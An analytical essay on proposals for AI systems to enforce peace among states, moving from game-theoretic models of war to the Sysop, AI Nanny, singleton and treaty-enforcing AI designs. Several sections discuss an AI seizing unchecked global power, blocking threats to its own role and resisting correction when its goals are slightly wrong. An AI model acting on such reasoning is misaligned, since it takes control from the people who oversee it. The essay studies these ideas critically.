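# AI systems as enforcers of peace and cooperation among powerful agents

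## Why agents who could gain from peace still fight and cheat

Several writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that AI systems should enforce agreements among powerful agents. An agent is anything that pursues goals by choosing actions: a person, a state, a company or an AI system. An enforcer detects breaches of a rule and either punishes them or makes them impossible, and a sanction is the penalty it imposes on an agent for a breach. These writers hope that with a good enough enforcer, no agent would gain from war, agents would keep their promises, and weaker parties would keep what the rules give them. No such institution exists, and the idea has been explored only in proposals, scenarios and laboratory experiments. Long before AI, political theorists and economists studied the question behind it: why do agents who would all be better off at peace so often fail to keep it?

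### Cheating and the fine that stops it

Game theorists usually start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate or cheat without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Cheating is the better choice whatever the other agent does, because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a cheater. Two agents who both see this end up with 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), each player needs to know only its own payoffs for this argument to work.

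Repetition can sustain cooperation. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who are usually credited with the game, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on their results, described a strategy of cooperating until the other side cheats, then cheating in every later round. With the payoffs above, that threat is enough to deter cheating if the chance of another round is always at least 50%. A betrayal yields 5 now and 1 in every later round, while steady cooperation yields 3 in every round. At 50%, both have an expected total of 6. So agents who expect to meet again, and who would survive a betrayal, may need no enforcer.

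Suppose agents need an enforcer, and it catches a cheat with probability q and then imposes a fine F. Cheating then costs q × F on average.

| The other agent | Cooperate | Cheat, no fine | Cheat, expected fine of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| cheats | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the enforcer catches cheating with probability q and imposes a fine F, cheating a cooperator brings 5 − qF, compared with 3 for cooperating. Cheating a cheater brings 1 − qF, compared with 0 for cooperating. Cooperation is therefore the best choice whatever the other agent does once the expected fine, qF, is at least 2, though at exactly 2 it only ties with cheating a cooperator. F can be 2 if detection is certain, but must be 20 if the enforcer catches one cheater in ten. With an expected fine of only 1.5, an agent does best to cheat a cooperator and cooperate with a cheater, so each has a reason to look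 like the one who will cheat. If the enforcer also fines innocent agents with probability e, deterrence depends on the difference between q and e, and the condition becomes (q − e) × F ≥ 2.

Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated both the chance of conviction and the punishment as government choices. A government influences the chance of discovery and conviction through its spending on police and courts, and it also picks the size and form of the punishment. Raising the fine usually costs less than catching more offenders, so rare detection with enormous penalties seems cheaper. This approach is doubtful among powerful agents, because nobody can collect a fine from a state that would lose less by fighting the collector than by paying.

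### Who pays for the enforcer

Detecting and punishing violations takes resources, but everyone benefits from the resulting cooperation, including agents who contributed nothing to enforcement. Economists call the temptation to leave enforcement to others second-order free riding. Agents could punish those who refuse to punish, but that also takes resources, so the same temptation arises at each further level.

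*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva, Traulsen and colleagues, 2010) models this problem. Groups of five form at random from a population of 100. Each member may put 1 unit into a joint project, where it triples and is divided among the other four. If everyone contributes, each gains 2 units. A player may also stay out and earn a safe 1. Over time, players copy whoever earns more. Some players punish individually, fining cheats after the fact at their own expense. Others contribute 0.7 in advance to a common fund for sanctions, which is roughly how a town pays for police.

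In the limiting case that can be solved exactly, the fund's supporters made up only a seventh of the population in the long run, because contributors who skipped the fund did better. Once the fund also fined those who had not paid into it, its supporters took over completely. Individual punishers, competing with the fund in its weaker form, made up about 95 percent of the population, but cooperation kept breaking down and restarting. It broke down because, when nobody cheats, agents who would never punish look exactly like those who would, and they can multiply unnoticed until cheating pays again. Payment into a fund, by contrast, is visible before anyone cheats. But members of the stable regime net 1.3 each instead of 2, because they pay for enforcement even when nobody cheats.

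These results may not carry over to war, because a state cannot opt out of having neighbors. Both kinds of punishment emerged only when players could stay out of the joint project. When Sigmund and colleagues made participation compulsory, free riders took over.

### Why bargains fail and wars follow

Unlike the two players in the dilemma, rivals on the brink of war can talk and split the stakes before anyone fights. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they don't always do so. Suppose the thing in dispute is worth 1, side A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. These two values are the disagreement point, which is what each side would get without a deal. They add up to 0.8, so the two sides together lose 0.2 by fighting. A is better off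 than at war with any share above 0.5, and B with any share above 0.3, so both gain from any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. These divisions form the bargaining range.

In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, the range of shares for A that both sides prefer to war runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, and its width is the total cost of war. Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100 who can each pay $20 to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. The result requires that neither side loves gambling for its own sake, that some true probability of victory exists, and that the stakes can be divided finely enough. These conditions are mild, and they make a common explanation of war, that no world police stops states from fighting, look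 incomplete. The lack of a world police explains why states can fight, but not why they would choose to when both would prefer a deal within reach.

One reason is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each gains by exaggerating them. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. If A puts its chance of victory at 0.8 while B puts A's chance at 0.5, A will refuse any share under 0.7 and B will concede no more than 0.6. They may fight even if they agree about the odds. Suppose A knows that it would win with probability 0.6, but not whether B would lose 0.3 by fighting, which is 60 percent likely, or only 0.1. B will concede 0.7 in either case, but will concede 0.9 only if it would lose 0.3. Demanding 0.9 therefore brings A either 0.9 or a war worth 0.5, for an average of 0.74. Since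 this is more than 0.7, an A that maximizes its average payoff will accept the 40 percent risk of war.

Asking B whether it is tough does not help, because B would say yes either way. B can give evidence by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilizing troops, but such actions are themselves dangerous. Fearon finds this problem in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, put the odds at even. Japan could not persuade Russia to be less confident, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's boasts about its troops, and a credible account of Japan's war plan would have ruined the plan. An enforcer that only punished aggression would not solve this problem. It would also have to learn both sides' secrets and report on them in a way that both believed.

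A deal can also collapse when both sides have full information. A commitment problem arises when both sides prefer an agreement to fighting but one of them will later have reason to break it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repetition, which made cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma, does not help here because the victim would not be alive to retaliate.

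Large advantages from striking first put states in the same position. Suppose the costs are still 0.1, and A's chance of victory is 0.75 if A attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A will respect a deal only if its share is above 0.65, and B only if A's share is below 0.55. No share satisfies both, although each side would still prefer a split near 0.6 to a war that they start at the same moment. A fairly small sanction of 0.1 on whoever attacks first lowers A's threshold to 0.55 and raises B's to 0.65, which makes the deals between them stable. But the sanction has to land on the attacker even when the attack succeeds, and that takes hard power, the ability to compel others by physical force or by control of critical systems. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often eliminate the range of stable deals; European leaders in 1914 had lived at peace for years with the weapons they suddenly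 feared. More often, he thought, such advantages narrow the range and leave less room for error. A shift in power over time can also defeat a deal, since the rising side cannot commit to asking for no more later.

Fearon's remaining explanation is that some stakes cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian war grew out of a quarrel over which prince should have the Spanish throne, which could not be shared. Fearon found this the weakest of his three explanations, because rivals can usually pay compensation, trade one issue against another or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did over construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate cause. On this view, a bargaining range exists even for a throne, but the parties cannot bind themselves to the deals in it. In the running example, a lottery that gives A the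 prize with probability 0.6 beats war for both sides before the draw. If B loses the draw, it holds nothing, while war is still worth 0.3 to it, so it does better by fighting.

Powell also thought that scholars had relied too heavily on private information to explain war. Seventy of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters tend to know each other's strength quite well. In 1939, British leaders became less willing to grant Hitler what he wanted as they became surer of what it was. If Powell is right, better intelligence alone would prevent fewer wars than one might hope, and the case for some means of binding the parties to an agreement is stronger. Powell adds that keeping the peace by deterrence means paying for armies indefinitely, a cost the simple model omits, and a state may come to prefer fighting one war.

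### The security dilemma and Hobbes's answer

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A homeowner can bar the windows without threatening the neighbours, but a navy built for defence can also be used to attack. Before the First World War, Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, and that fleet could also seize German trade and colonies, whether or not anyone in London intended it. When Germany built its own fleet, the British were also right to feel threatened.

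Even agents who all want the same outcome can fail to cooperate. Jervis uses Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters share a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit and ruin the hunt for the rest. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase a rabbit, and voicing that doubt spreads it. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the Persian–Afghan border, which considered what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built, or if both did, but never mentioned that neither might.

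The severity of the security dilemma depends mostly on how much a state would lose by wrongly trusting another. A state that could survive a betrayal can wait for clearer evidence, but one that a surprise attack would destroy has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Fearon fairly objects that mutual fear does not by itself explain why frightened states cannot strike a bargain, and that an explanation must also identify the missing information or commitment. Jervis's account still explains why parties might want an enforcer. He observes that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each party would give up its own power to cheat if the others lost theirs too.

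In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagined people living with no authority over them. They are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or in league with others, so nobody is safe and striking first is prudent. Promises do not protect them, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Small alliances offer little protection, because a slight gain in numbers on the other side is enough to invite an attack. Hobbes's solution is for all of them to hand their strength to one person or assembly, a "common power" frightening enough to make them keep their agreements.

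Hobbes wanted the sovereign's power to be undivided and unlimited. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he reasoned that any limit on a ruler requires a judge to decide when the ruler has crossed it. That judge is then the real sovereign, unless someone else must judge the judge, in which case the same problem recurs. Anyone designing an enforcer faces this regress. How much force the sovereign needs is less settled. Moehler argues in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature Is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* that the state of nature resembles a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so agents want to cooperate once they are confident that others will. An enforcer in that game mainly has to reassure people, which is easier than overcoming a constant temptation to cheat.

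Hobbes knew that his remedy, a common sovereign power, did not extend to relations between states. He wrote that kings face each other like gladiators, with weapons pointed and eyes fixed on one another, and keep forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. Yet he did not propose a sovereign to rule over them. Rulers in this posture still protect their subjects' industry, so it does not lead to the misery that individuals suffer without law, and there is less pressure to escape it. States would also find it hard to create a sovereign by either route he describes, agreement or conquest. Nothing would make an agreement to submit binding until the common power existed, and whoever disarmed first would be at the mercy of the rest. If one state tried to conquer the others, it would start the war they hoped to avoid.

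Advanced AI may worsen both main causes of war on Fearon's list, according to Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* Satellite images can show how many data centers a country has, but not which algorithms they run. And a country that built superintelligent AI first might become so strong that no outside penalty could hold it to its earlier promises. Delaney puts the chance of such dominance above one half if only one country has built superintelligent AI. A reader who had looked into the same question put it under 10 percent, mainly because nuclear retaliation is so hard to disable. The essay also suggests that AI might help prevent war, for instance if the system refused to help its owner subjugate other nations.

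### Three aims and four positions

People who want AI to act as an enforcer have different aims: enforced cooperation, meaning that agents keep rules they would otherwise gain by breaking; the absence of war; and protection of the weaker. In the bargaining model, peace does not guarantee that protection. If A would win with probability 0.95 and each side would lose 0.1 by going to war, B can expect −0.05 from fighting. B then does better to give up everything without fighting. The result is peace, and A may even keep its word, but B is left unprotected.

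There are four competing positions on how to secure peace and cooperation among powerful agents. The first would give a single AI system, or a group acting together, the strength to enforce rules on all other AIs. This is known as an AI Leviathan, after Hobbes's sovereign. The second would have rival states entrust their treaty to AI, using either a system they design together or separate agents that obey their owners unless an order would breach the treaty. In the third, many AI systems watch and sanction one another, with none in charge. The fourth relies on deterrence instead of a common enforcer, so each power holds back because the others could make it regret an attack.

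## One AI system with authority over all the others

The argument for placing a single AI system above all the others starts from the fact that peace among many independent powers lasts only while none of them breaks it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for an AI that would act for humanity's benefit, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) wrote, "It only takes one aggressor to make a war." Hobbes thought that states could live with this danger, but Yudkowsky had in mind powers that could wipe one another out.

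### The Sysop

Yudkowsky uses Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* as an example. In it, most people have become software and live in "polises", small computers that each hold trillions of minds. The polises are at peace, apparently because everyone is free, immortal and rich. Yudkowsky doubts that this would be enough. If attack beats defense at the limits of technology, one aggressive polis can conquer the others. If defense beats attack, no polis can conquer another, but a ruling class can create and torture trillions of minds inside its own polis, and no outsider can stop it.

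The first of these dangers grows with the number of independent powers. Suppose each new superintelligent AI founds its own polis, and each has a 1 percent chance of being an aggressor. The chance that none of the first 100 is an aggressor is about 37 percent, and for the first 500 it is below 1 percent. Yudkowsky compared this to flipping through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up. If an aggressor always wins, it is better to stop at one AI, because adding more would not help if the first were an aggressor. But the AI Leviathan that Dan Hendrycks describes rests on the hope that several good AIs could together restrain a bad one. If they could, a world with only one AI would have given up its best protection against that AI being bad.

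Yudkowsky's remedy was the Sysop (short for "system operator"), a superintelligent AI that would act as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. He called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It would watch every physical process and block violations instead of punishing them. People could do as they liked with their own matter, but if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house, the command would fail. Because cheating would gain nothing, deterrence would not require fines, and nobody would have to collect them from an agent strong enough to resist.

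The Sysop would do whatever the inhabitants asked, as long as its rules allowed it. It would refuse to kill anyone, give anyone more than their share of resources, or turn people into software against their will. Yudkowsky imagined an equal share of the Solar System for each of the six billion people then alive, with Earth perhaps left to those who preferred to stay biological. The rules would also protect minds that people create, so nobody could build a mind on a home computer to torment it. Anyone who made a new citizen might have to give it a minimum amount of computing power, so that people could not become poor by copying themselves.

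The Sysop has no fixed term and no court or legislature above it, so its own character is the only safeguard. Yudkowsky even left it to the AI to decide whether a Sysop was a good idea. He treated "no one entity can be trusted with power" as a factual claim, and thought that a benevolent AI that found it true would set up many independent civilizations instead. People who already believe the claim would have to hope that the AI came to agree with them after it had the power. Yudkowsky later moved away from building such a system. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post, contrasts an early talk he gave on the Sysop with his present call for a global ban on superintelligence.

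### The AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, thought nobody had any idea how to build an AI that would stay benevolent while it improved itself far beyond human intelligence. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he proposed a more limited AI to keep order while people worked on the problem. He developed the idea in a 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. The Singularity is the hypothetical point at which minds far beyond the human level transform the world unpredictably. Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, that it lets smaller and smaller groups do more damage, and that human agencies are too slow to keep watch. He also thought a permanent brake on technology was undesirable, so he proposed that the AI hold power only for a limited time.

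The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would watch the world through surveillance systems, both online and physical. Its force would come from a large contingent of robots and from connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the control systems of buildings. Its goals would include:

- abolishing disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods;
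- preventing any technology that threatened its ability to do its job;
- not changing its own goals, and not raising its own intelligence quickly;
- not doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance;
- staying open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it had misread its goals;
- ceding control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

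So the Nanny's term would end with another AI in charge rather than a return to human government. Goertzel called the 200-year figure somewhat arbitrary. He suggested that if people had not solved the hard problems by then, they might launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. The 2012 paper also discusses a Nanny that holds off the Singularity forever.

The majority rule gives minorities little protection. A measure that ruined 5 percent of humanity would pass if most of the other 95 percent did not mind. The Sysop's rules, by contrast, protect each individual whatever the majority thinks.

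Goertzel's case depends on the Nanny being much easier to build safely than a benevolent superintelligence. But according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. A commenter in the forum thread *Does Humanity Need an AI-Nanny?* argued that a cap on intelligence might not help much, because even an AI that never edits its goals can drift as the world changes, along with the definitions the AI uses to interpret it. The majority rule is also very complex to apply, since the Nanny would have to work out what billions of people would think of events that had not yet happened. Goertzel conceded that there was no perfect way to specify the goals. He wrote only "Oops" in response to the possibility that someone might spot a fatal flaw just after launch, when nobody could undo it.

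### The singleton and the problem of slow competition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the general term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. The Sysop and the Nanny would both be singletons, but so would a democratic world government or a global dictatorship. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) wrote that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. He favored a good one because it could solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable with many independent powers at the top.

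One of these problems can arise without anyone using violence or breaking a promise. In an earlier essay, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined minds that run as software and can copy themselves. Some spend part of their resources on things that make life worth living, such as art, play, friendship and idle conversation, while others spend everything on growth. Suppose the first kind doubles in number every 11 years and the second every 10, and the second starts out a thousand times rarer. The two will be equally common after about 1,100 years, and after another 1,100 the first kind will be a thousand times rarer. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, minds keep replacing parts of themselves with more efficient modules until no conscious being is left.

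A single country could tax pure growth and subsidize the better kind of life, but it would then fall behind countries that did not. Bostrom concluded that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent the loss. His argument is much weaker if play and friendship make minds more productive, or if those who value them start with most of the resources and can keep them.

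A singleton with this task would have to monitor how agents reproduce and grow, as well as whether they fight. It would need enough force to tax any agent and to keep out competitors that did not accept its rules. It would protect beings whose lives are valuable but who could not compete on their own. Nothing in the concept limits what a singleton may do or how long it lasts, so a bad one could be very hard to remove.

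Preventing violence would therefore not be enough to solve Bostrom's problem. The Sysop's property rules might partly solve it. A mind would have to give its copies resources from its own share, so it could not gain resources just by copying itself, but it could still buy up the shares of others.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed giving them up to an international authority. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to the United Nations on June 14 in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Under the plan, the authority would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and would inspect and license the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, because inspectors who fell behind the science would not recognize misuse.

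The monopoly also made detection easier. Inspectors who visit a country's own uranium plant have to judge whether it is making fuel or preparing for a bomb. If only the Authority may run such plants, inspectors who find any other plant have found a violation. In the deterrence model, this raises the chance of catching a cheat and lowers the chance of punishing the innocent. Baruch still worried about how quickly a country could build a bomb after seizing one of the Authority's plants. He estimated that it might have one within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

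Baruch therefore wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offenses such as possessing a bomb, seizing a plant or obstructing the Authority. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a penalty, but he insisted that no veto should protect violators in atomic matters. Delegates praised the speech, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

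Baruch had adapted an earlier American plan, written for a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the earlier plan relied more on transparency and cooperation for enforcement than on immediate punishment. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a third plan five days after Baruch's speech. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares all three.

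| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls dangerous activities | A UN authority, which also does all mining and refining | A UN authority, with mining and refining left to private industry | States, under a treaty that bans atomic weapons |
| Who punishes violations | Not the plan's main concern | The parties to the treaty, with no veto | Each state under its own laws, with the veto intact |
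| When the United States gives up its bombs | In phases, once the authority exists | In later stages, after a survey of Soviet resources | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

When the vote came in December 1946, ten members supported the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, which were that the Americans did not know about their atomic research or their uranium. Baruch's plan asked them to reveal both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and could still walk away. Gromyko's plan put the risk on the Americans instead by having them disarm almost at once. Each side wanted the other to take the dangerous step first, and no authority yet existed that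 could enforce a promise to follow.

Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that any inspection scheme could have reassured the Americans without exposing the Soviet Union to what it saw as a threat to its existence. They think the quarrel over the veto probably didn't matter. The Authority would have had inspectors and plants but no army, so the only real sanction against a great power was war, which states could threaten with or without a vote.

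Even a better plan would probably have failed. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials valued their monopoly on the bomb and expected it to last for years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Some obstacles would be greater for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies lead its development and that it is harder for outsiders to verify. A country that can reliably retaliate gains little from more nuclear weapons, while the strategic value of AI has no obvious ceiling. But Zaidi and Dafoe think the great powers' interests were more sharply opposed in 1946 than they are today. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes that a single monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The International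 Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957 with much weaker powers, took that more modest approach.

### Whether the first builder would simply rule

Goertzel saw two ways to set up a Nanny. The most powerful governments could cooperate, as they failed to do in 1946, or one party could build it without permission. One objection to the second way is that it would produce an ordinary dictatorship with more effective policing. Bess warns in *Plan B for Strong AI* (2020) that such machines would give their creators immense power.

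Yudkowsky and Goertzel both reply that an AI need not share the human weakness for power. In their view, people abuse power because evolution rewarded ancestors who did, and a designed mind has no such history. Yudkowsky supported a powerful AI only if this was true. But an AI could seek power without craving it, because resources help with almost any goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument. Goertzel answered that Omohundro's reasoning applied to AIs competing with equals, and the Nanny would have no equals. That answer is unconvincing because a Nanny with slightly wrong goals would still have reason to resist correction, even without rivals.

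It is also possible that the AI would be perfectly obedient, but only to its makers. Goertzel considered a secret override and gave two reasons why developers might not install one. First, people who suspected it existed might capture and torture the developers for the password. Second, an open, international and democratic project would make it harder to install one secretly. The first reason might deter a small company, but it would hardly worry a team protected by a powerful army. The second is better, but it gives up the idea that one party can act alone, and it requires that outsiders can check what the builders have made.

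### Whether the race to be first could cause a war

A rival can attack before the first builder finishes its system. In the bargaining example from the previous section, war was worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Suppose A is about to complete an AI that will control everything, and promises B a share. A will offer at most 0.5, because it would do better to fight than to give up more. If B thinks the promise will hold with probability r, and expects nothing otherwise, waiting is worth at most 0.5r to B. Since war is worth 0.3 to B, it will do better to attack unless it is at least 60 percent confident that the promise will hold.

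Defenders of a single enforcer can reply that the AI would create enormous wealth. If it made the prize ten times larger, half of it would be worth 5 to B, and B would need only 6 percent confidence to prefer waiting. This may be the best reply available, but it is weaker if B fears something worse than getting nothing, such as slavery or extinction. It also fails if B mainly wants to avoid living under A.

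Another reply is that rivals would have no time to attack. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI that had improved itself very quickly would develop new technology, become the Sysop and then offer everyone a share before any government could respond. Bess expects a gradual, messy series of improvements on the way to human-level AI, which would give rivals years to see a threat coming. Even if the final leap were sudden, they would have reason to act before it.

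The pressure to finish first could also make the winner's AI less likely to be benevolent. Yudkowsky recognized that a project that slowed down for safety might lose its lead, so he wanted any such pause to be short compared with the gaps between competitors. He was especially worried about a future in which computing power was so plentiful that crude methods worked as well as careful ones. Humanity might then survive ten leading projects, he thought, but not a hundred, because a single project that skipped the safety work would finish first. B should therefore have less confidence in A's promise.

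Goertzel expected governments to cooperate more readily once the dangers became obvious. The leaders of 1946 had just seen atomic bombs destroy two cities, and the danger led them to discuss a radical plan, but they did not agree on one. Zaidi and Dafoe list a few circumstances in which international control might have succeeded. One is a successful American attack on the Soviet atomic program. Another is rough equality between the two countries in both conventional and nuclear strength, which would have made it easier to find a bargain with the same obligations for both.

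## Rival states bind themselves through AI that follows their treaty

The Baruch Plan asked one side to take a dangerous step before any authority existed to protect it. Some writers think rival states could solve this problem by relying on AI to carry out their treaty, without putting one country's system in charge of everyone else's. The states might let an AI they design and build together enforce the treaty, or each might keep its own AI that follows the treaty and refuses orders that would breach it. Both designs address the commitment problem, which is worst when power shifts quickly between the sides.

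### Why a declining power attacks

Suppose states A and B divide a pie worth 1 every year. A would win a war today with probability 0.6, but B is growing fast, and from next year A would win with probability only 0.2. The winner of a war keeps the pie for good, and war leaves each side worse off by 0.1 of every year's pie. Both sides value each year's pie at 0.9 times the previous year's, so getting the whole pie every year from now on is worth 10.

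If A fights now, it can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 a year, which is worth 5. If A waits, B can give it at most the whole pie this year, worth 1. From next year B could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year from war, so it will concede no more than 0.3. A share of 0.3 a year starting next year is worth 2.7 today. Waiting is worth at most 3.7 to A, so A attacks.

B would gladly promise more. A deal giving A 0.6 of the pie every year would be worth 6 to A and 4 to B, while war now is worth only 5 and 3. But once B is strong, it could get 0.7 a year by fighting instead of the 0.4 the deal leaves it. A can see this coming, so it has no reason to believe the promise, even though neither side is hiding anything.

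Powell gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. No peaceful deal will hold if waiting a year to fight would improve what the rising side could secure, after discounting to the present, by more than everything the war would destroy. In the example, the improvement is 0.9 × 7 − 3 = 3.3, which is more than the 2 that war would destroy.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If A's chance of victory fell from 0.6 to 0.2 in four yearly steps of 0.1, B could give A the whole pie for four years and 0.3 of it each year after that. This is worth about 5.4 to A, so A would not attack. B would never gain by stopping the transfers and fighting.

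Powell argues that sudden shifts in power also explain the other commitment problems on Fearon's list. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to its rival. Some disputes are over sources of strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, and a state that gives one up will be weaker in the next round of bargaining.

An enforcer could remove A's reason to attack by fixing A's share of the pie. Any share from 0.5 to 0.7 gives A at least 5 and B at least 3, so neither would gain by fighting now. But next year, if A's share is 0.6, B could gain 0.3 a year by fighting its way out of the deal. The enforcer must be able to prevent this, or impose a penalty of at least 0.3 a year, even when B is at its strongest.

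### An enforcer that both sides build

*Freeing Thucydides*, a short and openly speculative forum post, proposes that AI could be this enforcer. The title refers to the Thucydides trap, the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake an established one. The author credits the central idea to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. Advanced AI might greatly speed up economic growth and shifts in power, and the author sees two ways for the resulting competition to end, both in a singleton. One power may outgrow the others. If nobody can be sure of winning, the rivals may instead let their AIs negotiate a settlement in which everyone gives up hard power in exchange for a guaranteed share.

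The post gives two examples of states that built an enforcer over themselves. The American states handed control of hard power to a federal government, and the members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty. Rival great powers have never done this. The author thinks an AI enforcer might succeed because its designers could strongly guarantee that it would follow fixed rules indefinitely, which no human institution can do. It could also receive and check each side's secrets, which would reduce the bluffing that leads to some wars.

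The plan works only if AIs can construct such a deal and people trust them enough to accept it. According to the post, opposed goals are not much of an obstacle, because even parties with incompatible aims would do better with a suitably weighted lottery than with a destructive war. Someone would still have to hold the loser to the result. The exception is a party that values its rival's losses for their own sake, since it would count the destruction as a benefit. A country could also prevent a deal by having bound itself in advance never to make one. Banning its AIs from bargaining would not be enough to prevent a deal, because its leaders could bargain themselves or use other AIs.

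A harder problem would be predicting what the enforcer will do. Someone who inspects an AI's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, cannot simply read off how it will behave. One side could also sabotage a system that both had trained, and every tool for checking the system needs checking too. The post argues that the parties need only enough confidence to make the deal better than the alternative, and that advanced AIs might provide it by training a successor together or holding its weights in joint custody.

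In the example, each side still needs to be quite confident in the enforcer before it disarms. Suppose both sides disarm under a deal that gives A 0.6 a year. If the enforcer turns out to favor B, A gets its share for one year and nothing after that. The deal is worth 6 to A if it holds and 0.6 if it doesn't, while fighting now is worth 5, so A should refuse unless it is more than 81 percent sure that the enforcer won't favor B. B faces the opposite risk and needs to be more than 72 percent sure. If each side lost 0.15 in a war instead of 0.1, these thresholds would fall to about 72 and 58 percent. If each lost more than about 0.17, A would not attack even without an enforcer.

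The author does not expect a lack of trust to be a major obstacle. By the time such a deal is possible, leaders may already depend on AIs to run their armies and economies, and the same AIs would explain why the deal was good. But a leader who depends on an AI for advice about the deal can't use that advice to check whether the AI is trustworthy.

According to the post, states could start with small agreements and extend them, without needing one grand bargain. The author expects this process to become permanent. If everyone prefers some settlement to continued rivalry, everyone also gains by putting hard power out of reach for good. A permanent arrangement is less attractive to a party that expects its values or bargaining position to improve, or that is unsure whether the settlement is good.

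The author also has doubts. Faster change makes commitment problems worse, even if higher stakes push the parties to negotiate. One power might gain a decisive advantage before the deals and checks are ready. And a settlement serves whoever holds power when the parties make it. If each AI serves its country's ruler rather than the country, a few rulers could take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent.

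One commenter objected that as the stakes rise, the fear of losing may become intolerable and lead to war. In the example, higher stakes alone do not have this effect, because a pie ten times larger would make both war and the deal worth ten times as much, and A would need the same confidence as before. The objection is stronger if the parties fear a failed deal more than a lost war. Another commenter asked whether AI would improve coordination faster than it increased the risk that someone takes everything. The post does not settle this question, though the whole plan depends on it. A also has to decide before its power collapses, so an enforcer that takes three years to build would come too late if the shift takes one year.

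### Replacing the old AIs step by step

Even if both sides want a jointly built AI, neither will want to be the first to hand over its weapons. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a way around this in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a race between the United States and China to build superintelligent AI. In one appendix, the two countries' AIs design a new system that has to carry out the treaty. Each country then gradually replaces its old AIs with the new one while the other side monitors the process.

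If one country breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI and all of its rival's infrastructure. A country could hide some data centers from inspectors, but once most of its infrastructure runs the new AI, the AI running there will search for the hidden ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues conclude that neither side needs to trust the other.

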